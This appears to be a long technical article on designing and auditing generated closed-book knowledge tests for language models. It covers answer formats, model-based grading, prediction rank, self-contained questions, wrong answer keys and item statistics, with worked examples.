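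A likely reason is that the generator takes the correct option from the source document but has to make up the others. For example, in the item on PEG, the sound core and the decayed outer layer are an obvious pair and the other two options look like filler, so someone who hasn't read the question has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

Ordinary candidates can't be assumed to get 61% from the options alone, because Chandak and colleagues had trained their model for this task. Without the training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro instead of 41%. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, hid the questions from three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no such training. With four options per question, average accuracy was 32.5% on MMLU and 26.7% on CommonsenseQA, but 58.0% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best ending to a passage.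 Even a model that sees the question may not use the clues in the options. Llama 2 7B scored only 45% on the generated astronomy questions, so it can hardly have been using all of them.

Anyone can run the same check on a new test by hiding the questions and measuring how far the models score above chance. Three models guessing independently would all answer correctly on an average of one in 64 four-option items. If all three answer an item correctly without seeing the question, its options probably need rewriting.

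Removing the answer options can change which model scores higher. The Olmo 3 team made multiple-choice versions of five sets of open questions. On trivia from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Qwen2.5 7B scored 92.1% with options and Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.9%. Without options, Qwen2.5 fell to 63.0% and Llama only to 70.9%. The scores with options measure how well the models recognise an answer, while the scores without options measure how well they recall it, which is usually closer to what people want to know from a test of closed-book knowledge.

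### Grading open answers

When a question has no answer options, testers need a way to grade free-text replies. Exact string matching is too strict, since it would mark "PEG" wrong when the answer key has "polyethylene glycol". Most testers therefore use another language model, either as a judge or as a matcher. A judge is given the question and the reply, and assesses whether the reply is correct without an answer key. A matcher is also given the key, and only checks whether the reply means the same thing.

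Chandak and colleagues compared these methods on hard mathematics problems, where a program could establish which replies were really correct. They measured agreement with Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each mark half the replies correct, they agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, π is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. The results for one candidate, Qwen2.5-7B, were:

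| Scoring method | Agreement with the truth (π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, most probable option text | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge, without the key | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B as a matcher, with the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a matcher, with the key | 0.98 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did far better than a judge with 671 billion, because a matcher does not need to know the answer. The very poor result for option texts is probably weaker evidence about small base models on factual questions, because Qwen2.5-7B had to work out the tested problems in writing, which scoring by probability does not allow.

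The ordering held on harder general questions. Two of the researchers graded replies by hand to 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Recent matchers agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. When strong judges without the answer key made mistakes, they accepted a wrong answer over 80% of the time. Such judges will therefore tend to inflate scores, probably most in narrow fields they know poorly.

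Every generated item comes with an answer key, so there is little reason to use a judge without one. However, a matcher repeats any mistake in the key and may reject a correct answer that is missing from it. Graders also need a rule for borderline replies, such as "the outside" when the key is "the decayed outer layer". The human graders accepted a reply only if it contained everything in the key, and allowed numbers to differ by up to 1%. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a candidate could fool a matcher by giving vague replies or listing several answers. They found that older models were poor matchers, so the choice of matcher matters, and *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites several studies in which model graders were biased or contradicted themselves. It is worth using the same matcher for all candidates and checking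 about a hundred of its decisions by hand.

Deleting the options from a finished multiple-choice test is a poor way to get open questions. Without their options, many questions don't make clear what kind of answer is wanted. Chandak and colleagues removed these, along with questions that had several correct answers, and lost more than half of their set. Majurski and Matuszek instead gave the generator separate instructions for open questions, which also produced more variety, and used a matcher to grade the replies. Short answers are easier to match, and *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tells candidates to answer in one to three words.

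Open questions suit chat models best. A base model may answer and then write another question, so testers have to supply worked examples and cut off the reply after the answer. Even then, the comparison with chat models is unfair, as the gap between LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B showed.

### How prediction rank works

Completion items avoid most of these difficulties for base models, since they involve no letters, options or instructions, and no grader.

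Consider an item that Sharma and colleagues took from a textbook on deep learning. It explains that the correlation between nearby gradients drops to zero in deep networks, and ends with "This is termed the". The answer key is "shattered gradients". Suppose the candidate's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, turns the key into two tokens, " shattered" and " gradients". Scoring then takes three steps:

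1. The model reads the unfinished sentence and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Sorted from most to least probable, " shattered" comes 180th.
2. The scorer adds " shattered" to the sentence, whatever the model itself would have written. The model now predicts the next token, and " gradients" comes 2nd.
3. The prediction rank for the item is the average, (180 + 2) / 2 = 91.

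Adding the correct first token keeps the second prediction fair, because scoring the rest of the key after a wrong first choice such as " vanishing" would make little sense. But the second token is easy to predict in a sentence about gradients, so it improves the average much as an article in the key would.

Prediction rank also penalizes synonyms fairly lightly. One of Claude's items defines "the decision-making component in reinforcement learning systems" and has the key "actor". A model that puts "agent" first and "actor" second gets a rank of 2, whereas exact matching would mark its answer wrong.

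A few very large ranks can dominate an average. If ten items have ranks of 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15, 80 and 12,000, the mean is about 1,212, almost entirely because of the last item. Sharma and colleagues use a 20% trimmed mean, which drops the lowest 20% and the highest 20% and averages the rest. Here that leaves 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 15, with a mean of 6.5.

The drawback of trimming is that the hardest fifth of the test hardly affects the score. If further training improved the correct token's rank on the last item from 12,000 to 100, the trimmed mean would still be 6.5, although the model had clearly learned something. In a specialised field, the hardest items may be the ones that matter most. A model that ranks the correct token first on at least 80% of the items also gets a perfect trimmed mean of 1, however it does on the rest. Sharma and colleagues also report untrimmed means, which showed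 similar trends, and anyone using the method would benefit from looking at both.

### Why rank instead of probability, and where rank misleads

Sharma and colleagues prefer to score a model by the rank of the correct token, though the token's probability seems a more natural measure. They prefer rank because language models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning they do not match how often the model is right. Conversational training makes this worse, and a chat model may be more sure of its first choice than its base model is without knowing any more.

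Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible tokens, and the second is correct. If training sharpens the distribution by squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1, the probabilities become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The correct token's probability drops from 0.3 to 0.24, but it still ranks second. Any change that only sharpens or flattens the distribution leaves every rank the same.

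Conversational training also teaches a model to reply to a user, so a chat model given half a sentence may favour tokens that would begin a reply. The correct token then drops in rank without any loss of knowledge. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that chat models are not optimised for completion, but argue that the task is still fair because both kinds of model first learned to predict the next token. They interpret the generally worse ranks of chat models as a loss of domain knowledge, but the ranks alone can't establish that. Asking the chat models open questions about the same facts would help show whether they had lost them.

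Ranks from models with different vocabularies are also hard to compare. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the small Qwen model that Malik and colleagues compressed has 248,320. If both models ranked their tokens at random, the correct token would rank about 16,000th on average in Llama 2 and 124,000th in the Qwen model. Trimming removes the worst of this problem, but a larger vocabulary still contains more tokens that can rank above the correct one.

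The tokenizer also affects a model's score. GPT-2 XL treats "supervised" as one token, while Llama 2 splits it into "super" and "vised". Suppose GPT-2 XL ranks "supervised" 9th and Llama 2 ranks "super" 9th. After "super", "vised" is nearly certain and ranks 1st, so Llama 2 gets an average rank of 5. It looks much better on this item only because its tokenizer splits the word. Restricting the test to answers that are a single token for every model tested would remove this distortion, but it would also exclude many technical terms.

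The Olmo 3 developers use a measure that avoids the problem, bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(answer key) / number of bytes in the key

Here P is the probability of the whole key, the product of its tokens' probabilities. In plain English text, each character takes one byte. If a model gives " supervised", including the leading space, a probability of 1 in 64, that is 6 bits over 11 bytes, or 0.55 bits per byte. Splitting the word into more tokens doesn't change the result as long as the product is the same. The measure works on models too small to score above chance on multiple choice, but because it depends on probabilities, it brings back the calibration problem. It is therefore better than rank for comparing base models from different families. Rank is more useful for comparing a base model with its own chat version, which normally has the same tokenizer.

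### Which format for which models

For base models with up to about a billion parameters, or larger ones early in training, completion items are the safest choice. Existing multiple-choice items can still be useful if the scorer uses the option texts or bits per byte. Fully trained base models with several billion parameters can usually answer by letter, but they are worth scoring both ways. Completion items scored by prediction rank work well for following one model through its training, since the vocabulary and tokenizer stay the same.

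Chat models should get open questions with short answers, scored by a matcher. Multiple choice is a reasonable substitute when grading has to be simple, as long as the order of the options rotates and the options don't reveal the answer.

Every question format favors either base or chat models, so it is safer to rank the two groups separately and to trust a difference between them only if it appears with both completion items and open questions.

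Whatever the format, the test should include about twenty questions whose answers every tested model almost certainly knows, such as what the capital of France is. If a model fails those, a low score on the specialised questions is not evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

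## Questions that cannot be answered without the missing source text

A question in a suitable format can still fail because it leaves out something the candidate needs. The generator writes with the source document in its input, so its questions may be unclear without that document. A closed-book test needs self-contained questions, which an expert who has never seen the source document can understand and answer. The three main ways questions fall short of this are referring to the unseen text, mentioning something without identifying it, and allowing several right answers.

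### Three kinds of missing context

The most obvious fault is a reference to the source text. One chemistry question in the textbook test by Majurski and Matuszek begins "Based on the descriptions provided" and covers the protective films on the Statue of Liberty's copper and on stainless steel. Candidates must also say whether the text mentions that the films can heal themselves, and the answer key is that the text does not address this. Candidates do not have the text. The film on stainless steel does heal itself in air, so a metallurgist would probably say so and lose the mark.

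Some references of this kind are harmless. A physics question asks which assumption about air resistance "the context" provides for calculating how far a projectile flies. Any physics student would guess the keyed answer, which is that there is no air resistance. The missing text matters more in a question about "the 50.0 L high-pressure gas cylinder described", which asks for the pressure after cooling and then for the pressure if 90% of the gas escapes. The key is correct only if the gas is still cold when it escapes, but the question doesn't mention this, and a candidate who assumes the original temperature will get a different formula.

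An unresolved reference is harder to spot. The answer key for "What day was the game played on?" is "February 7, 2016" because the passage is about Super Bowl 50, but without the passage, "the game" could be any game. The question doesn't mention a text, so a search for phrases like "the passage" would miss it. The question about which PEG "the conservators" used first has the same fault. Writing questions from research papers easily produces many more like these, about "the patients" or "the second experiment".

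The remaining fault is that some questions have several right answers but the key lists only one. The instructions for the test that Claude wrote for Sharma and colleagues called for unambiguous items, but one reads "Methods that make AI decision-making processes interpretable are called", with the key "explainable methods". An expert would more naturally write "explainable AI" or "interpretability methods". For another item, the key gives "reasoning explanation" as the name for the process of revealing the reasoning behind AI outputs, though "explanation" alone would be at least as good.

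Writing questions from a document does not prevent this problem. One mathematics question from Majurski and Matuszek's textbook test asks for an equation whose only apparent solution is a value that the equation excludes. The answer key gives (x − 1)/(x − 1) = 2, where x = 1 would mean dividing by zero. But x/(x − 3) = 3/(x − 3) is also correct, as are infinitely many other equations. A grader that compares answers with the key could mark all of these alternatives wrong. The question would work as a multiple-choice item if the other three options were wrong.

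### Human-written and corpus-cut items have the same faults

A person wrote the question about the game for SQuAD, a well-known set of questions on Wikipedia passages. SQuAD's writers expected readers to have the passage. Majurski and Matuszek used twelve existing question sets, and only one, on computer security, needed no reworking. Some of the others only needed answer options or a change from yes-or-no format, so the number of reworked sets doesn't show how many questions were unclear.

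Textbook sentences can depend on their context too. Sharma and colleagues picked 281 completion items by hand from a textbook on deep learning. One describes a network that alternates between processing an image locally and globally, and ends "Such networks are used for". The expected answer is "pose estimation", but researchers have also used these networks for object detection.

The items that the same researchers extracted from papers using fixed rules are often worse. One begins "This finding is consistent with" and breaks off after "infectious disease spread in highly coupled". The key is "metapopulation", but "populations" and "networks" would also fit, and the reader can't tell which finding is meant. Another, "The DBN is proposed by , it builds on multiple restricted", has a gap where the program deleted a citation, though anyone who knows the field can still easily predict the key,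 "Boltzmann". A third ends "Evolution is" and expects "genes", which even someone who knows the field could not easily predict.

Sharma and colleagues argue that having several valid completions worsens the prediction rank only slightly, because a knowledgeable model gives all of them a high probability. This is reasonable when there are few alternatives, since the key then falls only a few places, as "actor" did behind "agent". The trimmed mean also excludes the worst fifth of the ranks, which will often include those of the broken items.

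The argument is weaker for keys like "genes", since knowing about evolution does little to help a model rank that word first. It also fails when strong candidates have similar scores. If two models have trimmed means of 3 and 4, the difference may come from which synonyms they rank higher.

### How often people found faults

The best evidence on individual generated questions comes from Majurski and Matuszek's manual review. They drew 20 random questions from each of six subjects and recorded whether each question was well formed with a correct answer, and whether the source passage fully supported it.

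| Subject | Correct | Fully supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20 | 20 |
| Physics | 19 | 14 |
| Chemistry | 18 | 15 |
| Computer science | 18 | 18 |
| Mathematics | 18 | 18 |
| Psychology | 18 | 19 |
| Total (of 120) | 111 | 104 |

Nine of the 120 sampled items (7.5%) were faulty. With a sample of this size, the true rate for the whole test could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%.

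At least four of the nine faulty questions were missing context. Both computer science questions were unanswerable without the passage, one mathematics question omitted necessary information, and the Statue of Liberty question referred to the text. The mathematics question with infinitely many answers is a fifth. One physics question, by contrast, had an error in its answer about the torque on a person bending forward.

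However, the review did not count every question that lacked context. Four of the 20 physics questions refer to something the candidate cannot see: "the example", a cylinder "described", decay processes "outlined", and "the context". Most are probably answerable anyway, but the reviewers marked all four as correct even though they are not self-contained.

The figure of 104 is even less suitable as a measure of whether questions make sense without the source text. One physics question asks how to work out what fraction of a floating human body is under water. It is clear on its own, but the reviewers marked it as unsupported because the passage lacked the formula. They marked the question about air resistance as supported, even though it refers to "the context" and is therefore worse for a closed-book test.

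The figure of 111 may also be slightly too high. In one chemistry item marked as correct, the key implies that table salt melts at 700 °C, but it actually melts at about 801 °C. Reviewers checking 120 technical questions can miss a plausible error like this.

The human audit for *YourBench* was much larger and covered different document types, question types and levels of difficulty. Annotators saw the source passage, a summary of the document, the generated answer and the quotations supporting it. A question passed if at least two of its three raters found it clear, sensible and answerable from the passage and summary alone. About 85% of the 2,000 questions passed.

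This audit tested only whether questions were answerable with the source text. "Which PEG did the conservators use first?" would pass easily, because the passage shows which conservators it means. Annotators also had to reject questions that needed outside knowledge, even though a closed-book candidate has to rely on it. Generators were instructed to avoid phrases such as "as per the text" and, for questions on a single chunk, to use self-contained wording. But the audit did not measure how often they complied, so the 85% figure does not estimate the share of questions that would work closed-book.

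The individual verdicts are also less certain than they look. The annotators' agreement was 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement of 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of all ratings that were "valid". If q was also about 0.85, chance agreement is 25.5%, and two annotators agreed about 78% of the time. Two people who each marked a random 85% of the questions as valid would agree on about 75%. The margin over chance may be wider, since individual ratings could have been "valid" less often than the majority verdicts. Still, the overall average deserves more trust than the verdict on any single question.

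### What unanswerable items do to the scores

Suppose a share b of the items is unanswerable. A candidate scores t on the sound items and g on the unanswerable ones, so its overall score is

score = (1 − b)·t + b·g

Suppose 20% of the items on a four-option test are unanswerable, and two models with true scores of 70% and 60% can only guess on them. The stronger model would score 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 25 = 61%, and the weaker one 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 25 = 53%. Their order is still right, but both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 8. Detecting the smaller gap equally reliably would take at least 50% more items.

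The ranking can change if one model does better than chance on the bad items. Suppose the weaker model picks the right option on 70% of them by matching the generator's phrasing. Its score becomes 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62%, which puts it ahead of the other model's 61%, even though its accuracy on the remaining items is still 60%.

How likely this is depends on b, the share of bad items. To catch up, the weaker candidate needs an advantage on those items of (1 − b)/b times its true deficit. With b at 20%, this factor is 4, so a deficit of 10 points needs an advantage of 40. With b at 7.5%, the factor is about 12, so a deficit of 10 points would need an advantage of more than 100, which is impossible. A deficit of 3 points would need an advantage of 37, which is large but possible. A moderate number of bad items is therefore much more likely to change the order of close candidates than of distant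 ones.

In open-ended tests, guessing rarely works, so the same two candidates would score 56% and 48% if they failed all the bad items. Questions with several right answers can be more harmful here, because a candidate may be marked wrong for a good answer, which favors the one whose wording happens to resemble the generator's.

### Testing strong models with and without the source

A useful automatic check is to have several strong models answer every item twice, closed-book and then open-book. It works best without answer options, because options allow lucky guesses and can reveal what an unclear question is about. The results sort the items into four groups:

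| Closed-book | Open-book | Likely explanations | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The item is sound, or the models know this particular source | Check a small sample |
| Wrong | Right | The item is hard, the fact appears only in the source, or context is missing | Have someone read the question without the source |
| Wrong | Wrong | The key is wrong, there are several right answers, or the passage does not contain the answer | Compare the replies with the key and the passage |
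| Right | Wrong | The passage is misleading or damaged | Read the passage |

It would be tempting to delete every item that strong models fail closed-book. But these include the hardest sound questions, which are often the most useful ones for separating good candidates. Consider three questions on the conservation handbook:

- Which part of a waterlogged timber do large PEG molecules stabilise?
- Which PEG did the conservators use first?
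- Which PEG did the authors of this particular handbook (named in full) use first on the timbers in Chapter 2?

A model that has never learned about PEG will fail all three questions closed-book and answer all three correctly open-book. The first is a fair question on a specialised subject, the second is broken, and the third is clear, but hardly anyone could know the answer without the handbook. Because the results are the same for all three, a reader can tell them apart only by the wording and the nature of the fact being tested.

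A clearly worded question can still be impossible to answer without its source text. For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had people invent about 18,000 documents and write almost 90,000 questions about them. They told writers to ask "Where was John Smith born?" instead of "Where was he born?", so that each question would identify its subject. But John Smith and his birthplace exist only in the invented document, so no model could answer without reading it. The researchers intended this because they were testing how well models read, but it would make such questions useless in a closed-book test.

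TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with Wikipedia articles as sources, served as a comparison. Most of the models tested did about as well without the articles as with them. Whether a model fails without the source text therefore depends heavily on how widely known the facts are, as well as on how the question is worded.

The wrong answers are often more informative than the score. If several models give different dates in response to the game question, or respond with a request to specify the game, context is probably missing. If they all give the same answer but it differs from the key, the question may have another right answer or the key may be wrong. If they name a different preservative in response to a question about PEG, the question was probably clear and the models lacked the knowledge to answer it.

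### Why a right answer or a model's approval is not enough

Strong models do poorly when asked to report unanswerable questions. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) tested this with 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives example sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new sentences. The researchers made two damaged versions of each puzzle, deleting a random example in one and an example containing a word that the questions needed in the other.

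GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were told to answer "N/A" when the information was insufficient. Across the 106 damaged puzzles, GPT-5.4 abstained twice, Gemini six times and Claude 30 times. Excluding cases where the model had also abstained on the intact puzzle, which the damage can't explain, the counts were zero, two and 21. Claude's 21 abstentions were split almost evenly between the random and the targeted deletions, so it did not abstain more often when the missing example mattered more.

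The models also kept giving right answers. Gemini's score on one Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90% after an example was deleted that Gemini had labeled essential in a separate test. Its training data may have included the published puzzle or other information about the language, so a right answer doesn't prove that a question contains enough information.

In the separate test, each model saw the original puzzle, its answers and the damaged version, and judged whether the answers could still be worked out. The targeted deletion had removed a needed word from 46 puzzles. Gemini flagged 33 of these as unsolvable (72%), Claude 28 (61%) and GPT-5.4 23 (50%). The true detection rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers counted whole words and a solver can sometimes reconstruct a missing word from related forms.

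Knowledge questions are meant to test recall, so a correct closed-book answer is more reassuring for them than for translation puzzles. But someone who has a strong model approve every item should still expect it to miss a substantial share of the broken ones. It may help to give the model a more specific instruction, such as to restate the question in its own words and list everything it had to assume. For the game question, it would have to name a game or state that it cannot.

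Majurski and Matuszek had a model rate how clear each question was on its own. Questions from most generators got acceptable and fairly similar ratings, which suggests such ratings are too coarse to find individual bad questions.

### Using experts and simple searches

The most direct test is to show the question to an expert who has not seen the source, the answer key or the options. The expert does not have to know the answer, only to judge whether the question is clear, whether reference works other than the source could settle it, and whether more than one answer would be right. For the first PEG question, an expert could look up what large molecules do. The expert would ask which conservators the second question referred to, and would recognise that only the handbook could settle the third.

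Reading a whole test this way is slow, but an expert can estimate its quality from a random sample. If the expert finds no broken items among 60, the share of broken items in the whole test is probably below 5%. If the expert finds six, the whole test needs checking.

Before that, a simple text search can remove the most obvious cases, using terms such as "the text", "the passage", "the context", "described", "outlined" and "provided". Adding "describe" would also bring up a sound physics question about which term "describes" certain chaotic systems, so someone should check the hits before deleting them. To find unresolved references, the search should cover "he", "she", "this" and phrases such as "the study" and "the authors".

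Finding questions with several right answers takes a different check. A reviewer can prompt strong models to list every acceptable answer, then compare the lists with the key. For completion items, the models would list every phrase that could end the sentence. For the item about interpretable AI, the lists would almost certainly include "explainable AI", which would show the reviewer that "explainable methods" was only one possibility. Agreement between the models doesn't prove that an answer is right, but it helps the reviewer choose which answers to check.

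### Rewriting the questions

Many broken items contain a good fact and only need better wording. Majurski and Matuszek had a model rewrite the human-written questions in their comparison so that each made sense without the passage. For example, "What day was the game played on?" became a question about the date of Super Bowl 50 at Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara. They tried three models for the rewriting and got very similar overall results.

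When a question refers to the text, the rewriter should remove the reference and ask about the fact itself. The Statue of Liberty question could become "Which compound forms the protective film on stainless steel?", with the key "chromium oxide". The reviewers objected to "chromium oxide" in the original key because the textbook mentioned only "an oxide layer", but it is chemically correct. The rewriter should confirm it in another source, since the passage does not fully support it.

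To fix an unresolved reference, the rewriter needs to add the missing name, date or condition. The gas cylinder question, for example, should state whether the gas is still cold when it escapes. The rewriter needs the source passage to find this detail, and should add only what identifies the subject, because further detail can make the question easier.

If a question has several right answers, the test writer can narrow the question or add the other answers to the key. The completion item about interpretable AI could end "is known by the abbreviation", with the key "XAI". The "metapopulation" item would work better as a definition: "A group of separate populations of one species linked by migration is called a". When the alternatives are real synonyms, accepting all of them is simpler. A matcher can compare the reply with each accepted answer, and a completion test can use the best prediction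 rank among them.

Some items are not worth rewriting. Naming the handbook would make the question about the first PEG bath clear, but the answer would still be little known. Unless the test is meant to measure knowledge of that handbook, the item should be removed. If many items from one subject are removed, new ones should replace them so that the subject keeps its weight in the final score.

A rewritten question also needs a check that its meaning has not changed. Majurski and Matuszek used a model as a judge and also compared the embeddings of the old and new versions. Comparing embeddings can detect a change of topic, but a good repair often has to add several names and details, which lowers the similarity. A rewrite that changes almost nothing scores very well, even though the fault remains. It is safer to repeat the open-book check and show the new version to someone who has seen neither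 the old one nor the source.

### Preventing the fault during generation

Better chunks and clearer instructions can reduce rewriting. Breuer and Meyer (2024), in *Focusing on Students, not Machines*, a bachelor's thesis on generating exam questions, compared ways to split a 45-page script for a database course. Splitting it at every page break separated closely connected text 27 times. Splitting it into three-page blocks did so seven times, and a method that used the headings and page layout never did. That method may do worse on documents with less regular headings, such as lecture slides.

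The prompt in the thesis also explained that the question had to be self-contained because students would see it without the document or the other questions. This is more informative than a ban on certain phrases, because a generator can follow the ban and still write about "the game" without saying which game. The thesis did not test the prompt without the explanation, so the explanation's effect is unknown.

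Breuer and Meyer checked 75 questions from each of two generators by hand. GPT-4o's reference answers were right for 85% of its questions, and Llama 3 8B's for 75%. Most of the bad questions came from a few chunks that were very short or contained little information. Without those chunks, the figures rose to 91% and 80%. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the researchers removed the chunks after seeing which ones caused trouble. Still, checking the source chunks seems an easy first step for anyone who finds a cluster of broken items, before rewriting the items one by one.

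## Wrong answer keys and questions that are too easy

A question that makes sense without its source can still be a poor test. If its answer key is wrong, models lose the mark when they give the right answer. If every model answers correctly, the question raises all their scores equally and so doesn't help compare them.

### How wrong keys arise

A generator can misread the passage, as in the invented item that swapped the large and small PEG molecules. It can also read the passage correctly but reason badly from it. In the faulty physics item from Majurski and Matuszek's sample, the question is what torque the muscles of a person bending forward must produce about the heels. According to the key, choosing the wall as the pivot removes this torque. But the muscles must produce the same torque about the heels whichever pivot is used in the calculation.

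Other wrong keys come from faults in the source, as with the table that lacked some of Germany's renewable electricity, or from the generator's memory, as with the melting point of salt. Checking the key against the passage can catch a misreading, but it flags a fact from memory as unsupported whether or not the fact is true.

The key to a multiple-choice question can be right while another option is equally defensible. Llama 4 Maverick wrote a question about the primary mechanism by which antibiotics in livestock contribute to resistant bacteria in humans. The key is that antibiotics favour the survival of resistant strains. Another option, that resistant bacteria pass from animals to people through the food chain, is also a good answer because the question is about bacteria in humans.

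Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong models most. Suppose a model has learned the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It scores k + (1 − k)/4 on questions with correct keys but only (1 − k)/4 on questions with wrong keys, where it can get the mark only by guessing. A model with k = 80% scores 85% on the first kind and 5% on the second, while a model with k = 40% scores 55% and 15%. If 5% of the keys are wrong, their total scores are 81% and 53%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 28 but the ranking stays the same. The ranking may not hold if a model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the key, because it then gets marks for them.

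### What nine errors in 120 items show

The Wilson interval, which works well for small percentages, gives the range of true error rates that fit a result such as Majurski and Matuszek's nine faulty items in 120:

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the share of faulty items in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.075 and n = 120, the interval runs from 4.0% to 13.6%. A test of 1,000 items from the same generator could therefore contain anywhere from about 40 to 140 faulty items. Finding the same rate in a sample of 480 would narrow the interval to between 5.5% and 10%.

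Between one and four of the nine errors were wrong answer keys. The key to the torque question was clearly wrong, and the published descriptions don't give the cause of either psychology error or of one chemistry error. Most of the errors with a known cause were in questions that lacked context or had several right answers.

The results for single subjects are much weaker evidence. All 20 biology items passed, but by the same formula the true error rate in biology could be as high as 16%.

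Human-written tests also contain errors. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-annotation of MMLU that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU items. That error rate is well within the range for the generated test, so the sample is no evidence that generated items are worse.

### Why agreement among models is a poor filter

One way to remove wrong answer keys is to keep only the questions on which most of several strong models agree with the key. This also removes sound questions that are merely hard, as does deleting every question that such models fail closed-book.

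Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and the filter keeps an item if at least two of three models match its key. If the models make their mistakes independently, the result might look like this:

| Type of item | Number | Chance that each model matches the key | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and fairly easy | 750 | 95% | 745 | 5 |
| Sound and hard | 200 | 40% | 70 | 130 |
| Wrong key | 50 | 10% | 1 | 49 |

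The filter removes nearly all the wrong keys, but also 65% of the hard items. Hard items fall from 20% of the original test to less than 9% of the filtered one.

This may not matter if the candidates are much weaker than the filtering models, because they would probably have failed the hard items anyway. It matters more when a team has trained a small model on a narrow field. That model may correctly answer items about conserving timber that three large general models get wrong, and the filter removes the items that would show this advantage.

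When models disagree with the answer key, it is safer to treat that as a reason to check the question. *ARCH-B* (2026) used four models to screen 2,200 generated questions. The 147 that all four missed could have been hard, ambiguous or invalid, so people reviewed them by hand, along with 866 others that only one or two models answered correctly.

 

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists 27 items from tests in which a model has to pick the better of two replies. Every generative model in the panel disagreed with the answer key on all 27. Some keys were plainly wrong. In one case, the reply marked as better contained no Java code, while the other had a complete, correct Java program. Other items were matters of taste, such as a choice between flashcards in the requested format with factual mistakes and a more accurate reply that ignored the format.

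Another approach is to ask models to find fault with the key. *Proof2Hybrid* (2025), a method for generating mathematics tests, had four models judge each source item three times and kept items that received at least eight favourable verdicts out of 12. Hard items reportedly survive this filter because a model that can't follow a proof finds no flaw in it and so approves it. But a wrong proof that no model can follow will survive for the same reason.

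*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more specific check that compares the key with the most common alternative answer. If a model picks the alternative, the key is suspect. If both answers satisfy the question, the question is underspecified, and if neither does, it contradicts itself. This check suits generated tests well because the candidates' replies already supply the alternatives.

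### Item difficulty and discrimination

Two statistics from educational testing help find bad items once several models have taken the test. Item difficulty is the share of models that answer correctly, so a high value means an easy item. Discrimination is the Pearson correlation between the models' marks on one item and their scores on the rest of the test. A sound item should have a positive value, because models that do well on the other items should be more likely to get it right.

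In this invented example, six models answer five items, and 1 means that the reply matched the key:

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difficulty | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | |
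| Discrimination | none | 0.69 | 0.46 | −0.56 | 0.45 | |

Every model got item 1 right, so its marks don't vary and the correlation is undefined. Items 3 and 4 are equally difficult, but the best models got item 3 right and item 4 wrong. Suppose item 4 asks which part of a timber large PEG molecules stabilise, and the answer key wrongly gives "the sound core". If A, B and C all answered "the decayed outer layer", correcting the key raises the item's discrimination from −0.56 to 0.93. It also breaks the tie between C and D at three marks, giving C four and D two.

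*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a theoretical basis for this check. If a single ability determines how likely a model is to answer each item correctly, no item should correlate negatively with the total score, so an item that does is more likely to be invalid. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found one MMLU item with a discrimination of 0.84 and others near or below zero. Some MMLU-Pro items also discriminated poorly, even though experts had reviewed them.

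*Assessing student learning in quantum computing* (2026) aims, as a rule of thumb, for a difficulty between 0.3 and 0.9 and a discrimination of at least 0.2, preferably 0.3. Those thresholds come from tests for students, and there are usually more students than candidate models. Roughly a fifth of items with a true discrimination of 0.3 would measure as negative by chance with ten models, compared with about 3% with 40. Results from a small panel can therefore help decide which items to read first, but they don't justify deleting items automatically.

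A sound question can also have a low value because it covers something the rest of the test neglects. If 40 questions are about wood and four are about leather, a model that specialises in leather may do well on those four and badly overall. Deleting the leather questions would make the test more consistent but narrower.

### Valid questions that are easier than human ones

A test with no faulty items can still be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests reasoning about negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. Both are open-book, so the results are more relevant to question writing than to recall.

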